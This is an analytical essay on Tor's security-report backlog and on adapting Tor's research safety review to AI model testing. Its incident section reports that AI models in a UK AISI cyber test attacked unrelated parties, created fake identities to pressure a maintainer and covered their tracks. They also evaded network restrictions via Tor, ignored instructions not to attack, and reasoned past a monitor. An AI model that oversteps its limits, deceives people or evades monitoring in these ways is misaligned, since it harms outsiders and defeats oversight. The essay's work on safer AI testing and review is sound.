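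The increase reflects how hard people were looking more than the quality of Tor's recent work. Two of the faults had been in the code since a test version from 2005, so human reviewers had missed them for two decades. Others came from newer code, especially a feature added in 2023 that sends one connection's data over two circuits for speed.

It is harder to establish how many of the 32 came from AI. Tor's developers credited several serious findings in the September 8 release to "the exciting and controversial world of LLMs" (large language models), according to the release notes that James (2026) forwarded in *Security Release 0.4.9.12*. In the changelog, they gave the same explanation for the September 23 release. Together the two releases account for 18 of the 32 numbers, or 56 percent. But Tor did not say which findings came from AI, so people may have found some of the 18 unaided, and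 AI may have contributed to the other releases. Outsiders could make an accurate count if Tor published the answers to its question about models.

At least one fault in the September 23 release mattered for anonymity. Tor Browser keeps a user's visits to different sites on separate circuits so that nobody can easily link the visits, and a malicious onion service could break that separation. A project that discarded every AI-assisted report would risk missing faults like this.

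### What a stream of repairs costs

The Tor Project's *Security Release 0.4.9.12* announced that Tor would release a new version every two weeks because of the "recent flurry of security issues". By November 13 Tor had released 12 versions in less than eight months, and some had problems. An error in the May 6 release emptied the list of servers that new users' software contacts first, so Tor released a replacement the next day. The June 23 release went out without an official announcement. A change in late October made older clients shut down, and the developers partly reversed it a week later. Haste may not have caused all of these problems, but a small team that releases this often has less time to test.

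Volunteers also have to install each version for its repairs to make users safer. In a comment under the September announcement, a volunteer who ran bridges complained that Tor's official ready-made bridge packages still contained old software, and threatened to shut his bridges down until Tor updated the packages. He later wrote that he had stepped down for the time being.

The flood of traffic that hit Tor's relays in November shows how a backlog might leave them exposed. The Tor Project's *Security Release 0.4.9.17* (2026) described one repair as especially important for the relays' defenses. Relays had been limiting each IPv6 address separately, but an ordinary network has so many of these addresses that an attacker could keep switching to new ones. Tor numbers its tickets in order, and this fault was ticket 41344. Ticket 41345 concerned a remote crash that Tor repaired on September 8,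 so the developers had probably known about the weaker defense for more than two months. They may have considered it less urgent or harder to fix than the other faults, but every other fault in the queue left them less time for it.

### Research papers as a second queue

Tor's developers also have to decide which academic papers to read. In April 2026, people on a Tor mailing list discussed how many papers Chinese universities were publishing about detecting and unmasking Tor traffic. David Fifield, who studies internet censorship, looked up one professor's publications and found 14 in English already that year, almost one a week. In *Chinese research grant 2023YFB3106700* (2026), he guessed that at least 80 percent were "inconsequential dreck, hardly worth the time to triage".

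His figure is a guess about one laboratory's papers, based on experience with similar ones, and he had not reviewed all 14. Even if it is right, about three of the 14 would be worth reading, and someone would have to look through all of them to find those three. Fifield gave an example of what a reader might miss by ignoring such work. A 2019 Chinese patent application described a system for writing firewall rules, and in 2025 other evidence confirmed that the company Geedge Networks used that system in its filtering products.

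The discussion had begun with a question about who funds this research. Fifield had found a researcher's CV that listed a grant from China's National Key R&D Program for "Research on Generalized Security Theory for Dark Web Suppression". He then searched for a grant whose number was exactly 100 lower and found three publications that acknowledged it. One proposed a framework for suppressing darknets, and another was about detecting obfs4, which disguises connections to Tor's bridges.

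This is good evidence that the Chinese state has funded research meant to suppress networks like Tor. The evidence about the professor's papers is much weaker. His home page listed two national grants, worth about $1.4 million and $180,000, for work on network processors and secure switches. Another participant thought he belonged to the same research network as the holder of the suppression grant, but that does not show who paid for any particular paper.

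Tor's developers can learn from attacks that a censor's researchers publish, but those researchers have little reason to explain the attacks privately first or help fix the flaws.

### Disclosures that nobody can confirm

Fifield found another problem in a 2020 paper on Napping Guard, an attack that locates onion services. The paper says its authors "report the design flaw to the Tor project", but he could find no details of a report. *Knock-Knock*, a later paper by some of the same people, makes a similar statement. In *"Napping Guard" (2020)—was it reported to Tor?*, Fifield asked whether the Tor Project had ever received either report.

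Georg of the Tor Project replied that he had found nothing about the first paper in a quick search of his own inbox, and no report of the second in the archive of Tor's security address. He said the researchers might have used another channel, or he might have missed something. Tor's developers already knew about the second paper and had opened a public ticket for it, which was still unresolved.

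The search shows that nobody can easily check such a claim, though it doesn't prove either one false. A sentence claiming responsible disclosure takes seconds to write and makes a paper look better, and reviewers usually have no way to test it. Once the paper is published, the authors can list it on their CVs whether or not they told Tor. Credit from Tor is harder to earn without giving notice, but academics care much more about the paper, so Tor has little influence over them.

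Giving every report a dated receipt number would solve most of this. Authors could cite the number, and reviewers could ask the developers to confirm it. Tor's internal proposal to open a confidential ticket for each report would have supplied such numbers. AI developers could do the same, including for reports they reject. Honest testers also need these numbers, because they have little proof that they tried to report an attack if the company sends no proper answer, as happened with SpaceXAI in 2025.

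### When attacks on AI models are automated

AI developers face a similar surge in reports, since a program that finds one working jailbreak may produce hundreds of variations overnight. The UK AI Security Institute's automated method for attacking closed models shows that such programs can work well. According to HackerOne, the number of bounty programs that cover AI systems doubled in two years, while valid reports of AI vulnerabilities rose 222 percent. If both figures cover the same period, each program received about 60 percent more valid reports on average. These figures exclude invalid reports, which also take time to check.

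AI companies have one advantage over curl's maintainers in checking reports. To judge a claim about code, a maintainer often has to follow a long argument about how the program behaves. An AI company can run the reported prompt many times and see what happens. It can also check its records for whether the reporter received the answer she submitted.

The number of reruns matters, however. If a jailbreak works once in five attempts, and the attempts are independent, ten reruns will all fail with probability

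0.8^10 ≈ 11 percent.

A company that stopped there would dismiss about one in nine such reports as false. With 30 reruns it would dismiss about 0.1 percent, and the extra reruns take only computing time.

Deciding how dangerous an answer is can take much more work. A program can spot obvious failures, but it may take a chemist to tell whether instructions for a weapon would work. A company also has to recognize when 300 prompts exploit the same weakness, or it will pay 300 times for one discovery. It would do better to pay for each distinct weakness, reported with examples, than for each prompt. Grouping reports by weakness matters even more with tools such as FLARE-AI, which can send one report to several companies, because each company may otherwise repeat the work.

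### Filters and newcomers

Most ways of shortening the queue also keep out some of the people an open invitation was meant to attract.

| Remedy | Example | Cost to a newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Demand a working demonstration | Tor, for AI-generated findings | Time and skill, but no track record needed |
| Require a good record of earlier reports | Node.js | Exclusion until they have built a record elsewhere |
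| Run separate public and private programs | GitHub | Depends on how people gain entry to the private one |
| Pay for repairs | Google's Patch Rewards Program | No money for someone who can find a fault but not fix it |
| Stop paying | curl | Loss of income, though anyone can still report |

A demonstration is the fairest test of a report because it depends on the finding, not on who reports it, so someone using a pseudonym can also pass. The test will filter out fewer reports as AI tools get better at writing demonstrations, but a working demonstration is evidence of a real fault whoever wrote it.

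Reputation is easier to check, and Node.js now requires a minimum "Signal", HackerOne's score for the quality of a person's past reports. This should stop many careless senders, but it treats a beginner with an excellent first finding much like a spammer. One compromise would be to let people without a record have one report open at a time and raise the limit as their reports prove valid. Someone could evade the limit by opening many accounts, which is easier on a public bug tracker than at an AI company that charges for access.

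In July, GitHub split its bug bounty into a public and a private program (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). AI developers already do something similar when they invite selected testers to private campaigns. This protects the staff's time, but good newcomers can be overlooked in a public queue that gets less attention.

Removing the money deters people who send reports only to be paid. Tor still received useful reports after the fund paused, and its two largest batches of repairs came months later. Some of those reporters may have hoped for a reward, since the bounty page still mentioned one. curl's developers went further and threatened to ban and publicly ridicule people who wasted their time. That threat may deter an anxious student more readily than the owner of an automated system.

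Paying for repairs would address the Internet Bug Bounty's complaint most directly, because Tor and curl publish code that outsiders can fix. Nobody outside the company can repair a closed AI model, so the closest equivalent would be a set of test cases that includes variations of the jailbreak that a new filter should block and harmless requests that it should let through. Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 caused more harmless programming requests to be blocked, so test cases with harmless requests could be worth paying for too.

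## Late 2026: Tor's safety review tried on a study of an AI model

Before an experiment begins, Tor's safety board asks researchers to answer its four questions and check their plan against its nine guidelines. Suppose a university team did the same before measuring how often a popular chatbot answers dangerous biology questions that its developer meant it to refuse.

### The four questions

The team hopes to learn the chatbot's failure rate, meaning how many of every 1,000 dangerous questions it answers. Outsiders mostly have only the developer's own figures, and a developer's safeguards can have large gaps. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. A test of the public chatbot would not have found that gap, but the gap is a good reason not to rely on developers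 alone.

The team plans to write 200 questions, ask each one five times through its own account, and record whether the chatbot refuses. A biologist will then judge whether any answers it gives would help somebody cause harm.

The main risk is that someone could steal those answers, a court could demand them, or a team member could misuse them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its public systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a similar attack on a university laboratory with weaker security might expose sensitive data. The list of questions is also sensitive, because it shows what experts consider dangerous.

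The team can't remove this risk by collecting less, because the precision of its result depends on how many dangerous answers it gets. If the safeguards fail in 1 percent of attempts, 1,000 attempts produce about ten such answers. With k failures, the typical error is about 1/√k of the estimate, or 32 percent for ten failures and 10 percent for a hundred. To be about three times as precise, the team would need ten times as many dangerous answers. (The true error would be larger, since five attempts at the same question are not independent.)

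A better plan would use stand-ins, which are questions that the safeguards should block but whose answers are in standard textbooks. If 900 of the 1,000 attempts used stand-ins, the expected number of dangerous answers would fall from ten to one. But the safeguards may work better or worse on stand-ins than on dangerous questions, and the remaining 100 attempts would check this only roughly. Even if the safeguards failed 1 percent of the time, there would be about a 37 percent chance (0.99^100) that the model would refuse all 100.

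The last question is whether the benefits outweigh the remaining risks. For the stand-ins they clearly do, so a sensible reviewer would let the team start on those at once. For the dangerous questions, it depends on how much the model's answers would add to what an attacker can already find, and on who would see them. The reviewer would have the team hold off on these until it had explained who would read the answers, on what machine, and when it would delete them.

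### The nine guidelines

| Guideline | Does it carry over? | In the biology study |
|---|---|---|
| Use a test network whenever possible | Changes | A test copy of the chatbot could give equally dangerous answers, so stand-in questions work better |
| Attack only yourself or your own traffic | Holds, but protects few people | The team uses its own account, but the possible victims are elsewhere |
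| Collect only data that is safe to make public | Fails for the answers, holds for the scores | A dangerous answer is itself the hazard |
| Collect no data you don't need | Holds | Fewer dangerous answers make the result less precise |
| Take reasonable security precautions | Holds, more strictly | A leak could harm people with no connection to the study |
| Limit the detail of the data | Holds | The team publishes failure rates for broad subjects, not for single questions |
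| Make sure the benefits outweigh the risks | Holds, but is harder to apply | The worst outcome is very unlikely and very bad |
| Consider what other people's data could add | Changes | A reader could combine the answers with scientific papers or other chatbots' answers |
| Consider whether users meant the data to be private | Fails | The team handles no users' data |

The people a Tor experiment might hurt are mostly other users of the network, so researchers who keep to a private network or to their own traffic protect nearly everyone at risk. But the biology team could follow both guidelines and still produce something that endangers people who have never used a chatbot.

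The guideline about publishable data fails most clearly, but part of it can be kept. *Guidelines for Performing Safe Measurement on the Internet*, a 2025 draft by Learmonth, Knodel and Grover that has since expired, adapts Tor's guidelines for studies of the wider internet. It suggests masking, which means recording that a certain kind of content occurred, or how long it was, without keeping the content itself.

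The biology team could do this by having its biologist grade each answer and then delete it. The team would keep the grade, the time, and a hash, which is a short code computed from the answer that can't practically be turned back into it. If the developer disputed a result, it could look up the answer in its own records and use the hash to confirm it had found the right one. But the developer, whom the team is criticizing, would then hold the only copy, and if it deleted that copy, nobody could check the biologist's grade. That risk seems acceptable for most dangerous answers. For disputed ones, a trusted third party could hold a copy for a fixed time.

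Tor's guideline on other people's data concerns the privacy risk that a harmless-looking data set may identify somebody when combined with another. Similarly, several harmless-looking answers in the biology study may combine into a dangerous one. A reviewer would therefore have to judge all the answers together, which requires expertise in biology as well as security.

### A tested model that attacked strangers

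The chatbot in the biology study only produces text. Many newer models can also run programs and use the internet, so testing them can harm people directly.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran such a test in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how staff compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into to find a protected piece of data. They ran seven models through the ranges, 122 times in total. They switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks and gave the models internet access to download tools.

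In ten of the runs, models took 19 actions against real people and organizations that had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs went out of bounds.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project on GitHub. It created fake identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting the code, and when someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, and agents in later runs found and used the accounts it had left behind. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

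The actions began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, which the model was using to get around restrictions on GitHub. They stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI then told GitHub and the others affected, and published its account on August 4. In 2014, by contrast, Tor's developers had to work out for themselves which users an attack might have exposed.

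Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* praises AISI's technical report as thorough. But it questions why AISI was running such a test without better live monitoring four days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident.

AISI and Anthropic both published further analyses on October 23. In AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst case in simulation. They started from the point in the recorded run where Mythos 5 was about to submit the code, and edited the summary of earlier work that the model continued from. They added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, or that the internet connection was real.

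With about four of these additions, the model, when asked directly, usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. With all 16, it still attacked in every trial. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 trials. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they had described an attack as harmful.

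Anthropic was guarded at first. In August it spoke of "the need for a broader conversation" about how to test such agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). By October it judged the conduct much more harshly. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the company found severe overreach and dishonesty.

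### What a test network would have required

AISI had partly followed Tor's first guideline, since the target was a simulated network but the model could leave it. To follow the guideline fully, AISI would have had to close the internet connection and put copies of the necessary tools on a server inside the range. That would have made the test less realistic, because a human attacker can use the whole internet, and a model without access may seem less capable than it is. AISI could still have opened the connection after seeing how the models behaved without it.

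Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about 21 percent of its runs. If it had tried to do so equally often on a closed network, ten trial runs would have revealed at least one attempt with probability

1 − (34/43)^10 ≈ 90 percent.

This is probably too optimistic, because some of the July runs influenced others and a model may behave differently in a simulation. But AISI also had a more direct warning in its own July 21 post, which reported that models had cheated in all its tests of hacking ability. Anyone answering the safety board's third question, about risks, would have had to explain what would happen if a model cheated with an open internet connection.

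The plan's claim that the network is closed needs to be tested. Anthropic has described four other incidents, in tests that an outside partner had built. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In one test, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. A reviewer who read only the plan would have found nothing wrong. Before each run, somebody needs to try to reach an outside address from inside the test network, and start the run only if the attempt fails.

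Instructions can't replace a closed network, as the 3 attacks in 25 trials show. Monitoring helps, but it has to cover the model's actions as well as its stated reasons. Anthropic found that a monitor reading Mythos 5's written reasoning would have missed the attack on the software library, because the model had argued so persuasively that its surroundings were simulated. In July, the alarm came from network traffic.

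The guideline about attacking only yourself also has to change. A researcher who studies Tor chooses the target, so choosing herself is mostly enough. In AISI's case, the model, not AISI, chose the maintainer as a target. Researchers testing an agent therefore have to make sure the agent can't reach anyone else's systems. AISI (2026) reached the same conclusion in October, writing that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. It no longer grants internet access by default, and it has been adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

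An AI model tested on a closed network may act differently if it works out that it is in a simulation. Tor's researchers do not face this problem, because the Tor software runs the same way in Shadow as on the real network. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replay because it recognized the simulation too often for them to trust the results. When Anthropic replayed the attack on the software library with two newer models, the models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. AISI's open test therefore produced evidence that a closed one might not have. That is a good argument for realistic tests, but it does not justify giving a model three days of access to strangers with nobody watching.

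### Who could review such a study

The Tor Research Safety Board, whose members are mostly outside researchers, promises that Tor will put its own design decisions and data collection through the same assessment as outsiders' experiments. AISI's accident shows why this matters, because experts at a respected institution ran the July test.

University ethics boards can already forbid a study, but they mainly review research on human subjects, and the biology team collects nothing about people. Such a board would probably have objected to little in AISI's plan either, since the maintainer was not meant to take part. Learmonth and colleagues want review boards to be better equipped to judge internet measurements, and judging AI tests would require still more expertise.

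Conferences can reject unsafe research, but by the time their reviewers read a paper, the dangerous answers have existed for months. Conference review is more useful as an incentive. Tor's board wants reviewers to expect a safety section in every paper about Tor, and researchers who know they must write one may plan more carefully. This would have little effect on companies and government institutes that publish on their own websites.

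A government institute such as AISI can employ weapons experts and handle secrets, which a volunteer board of academics would struggle to do. But it shouldn't be the only reviewer of its own experiments, and AISI has brought in METR to review the July test independently. AISI's work with Anthropic and OpenAI is voluntary, so it depends on the developers' goodwill, and a critic of either company might hesitate to send AISI her plans.

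METR comes closest to having both the staff and the access. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. On July 28, the day AISI discovered its incident, METR published a guide to what outside investigators of such incidents should ask and what access they might need. It is also investigating the four incidents that Anthropic described. So far, though, METR has mostly examined developers' models and claims rather than advising outsiders on how to test a model safely.

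For the biology study, a small panel would probably work better than any of these bodies alone. It would need a biologist to judge the answers, a security expert to judge the storage, and at least one member who has no access agreement with an AI developer and no funding from one. A study of an agent would need somebody who could inspect the test network.

### How freely METR and company staff can talk

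Any reviewer of AI research has to be able to publish things that a developer dislikes. METR's recent work for Anthropic is a useful test of this. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by acting against the company's intentions.

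They thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

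That is to Anthropic's credit, but readers can learn only a limited amount from an unused veto. If a developer blocks a harsh review, the public may never hear of it, so the published reviews could be more favorable than the full set. METR's terms have since improved. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

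In May, METR (2026) had already published its judgment that an earlier version of Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), an article on a Japanese news site, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team in October, and it has no veto over the publication of their risk analysis.

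Employees have less protection than METR does. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gave both sides in "OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks" (October 2026). OpenAI said that an investigation had found the three broke its policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

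The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a rule on confidential information while telling an evaluator something it needs to know. Outsiders would have to see the rules and the messages to judge whether OpenAI was fair. Even if OpenAI was fair, an employee who isn't sure what she may tell METR now has a strong reason to say less.

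If a reviewer of the biology study wanted to ask the developer's staff how the safeguards work, the developer would need to give them clear permission in advance to answer. Anthropic's agreement with METR on the four incidents, for example, allows Anthropic employees to share confidential information with the investigators. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides have to agree to extend it, though Anthropic writes that it intends to give METR as much time as it needs.

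### Would review slow critics down or tame them?

Tor's 2015 draft rule let researchers go ahead if they heard nothing for about seven days. The same rule would suit the stand-in questions, and it would limit the delay for researchers who may see a safety review as one more obstacle to exposing a company's failures. Applying it to the dangerous questions would be reckless. The team should wait for an answer before using those, but it could work on the stand-ins in the meantime.

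The risk that the review will weaken the test is more serious than the risk of delay. If the reviewers told the developer about the plan, the developer could block the 200 questions before the test began, and the team would then measure a safeguard that worked only on those questions. The reviewers should therefore keep the plan from the developer. But if the developer doesn't know about the study, it may ban the team's account.

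The reviewers could solve this by holding the registration. A company that flagged an account could ask them whether it belonged to a reviewed study, and would learn nothing until it asked. Registering with the company, as Longpre and colleagues proposed, is simpler but gives it advance notice. Either way, the company would have to agree to check before closing the account.

The reviewers should also consider only whether a study might harm other people, not whether it would embarrass the developer. Tor's board already limits itself to safety, and for most studies its advice, without formal approval, would be enough. But if a study collects instructions for weapons, a university would be right to require approval for that part, because one careless team could do lasting damage.

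Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly welcomed harsh criticism. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, quotes him as writing that "something would be wrong" if a company of Anthropic's size did not face it almost daily. A commitment from Anthropic not to ban people whose studies have passed an independent review would help critics more than encouragement does.

### Credit that a company has not earned

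The opposite worry is that review makes a company look safer than it is. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a real check on it, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to decline the audit.

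METR's reviews show that it does not simply approve what it is given. The point about authority still holds, because METR can publish a criticism but can't make Anthropic act on it. People may also remember only the verdict. In the heading for the October review, Mowshowitz notes that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low, and a company could quote only the second half of that.

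Tor's board avoids much of this problem because it assesses experiments rather than Tor itself. If a panel approved the biology study, it would be endorsing how the team handled dangerous answers, so the developer could not fairly present that as an endorsement of its chatbot. The distinction would be less clear if the same organization also graded the developer's models, which is a reason not to give METR both jobs.

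A developer could still boast that it welcomes independently reviewed research. To let people check that claim, the panel could publish a list of approved studies after they end, including any cut short because the developer closed an account.
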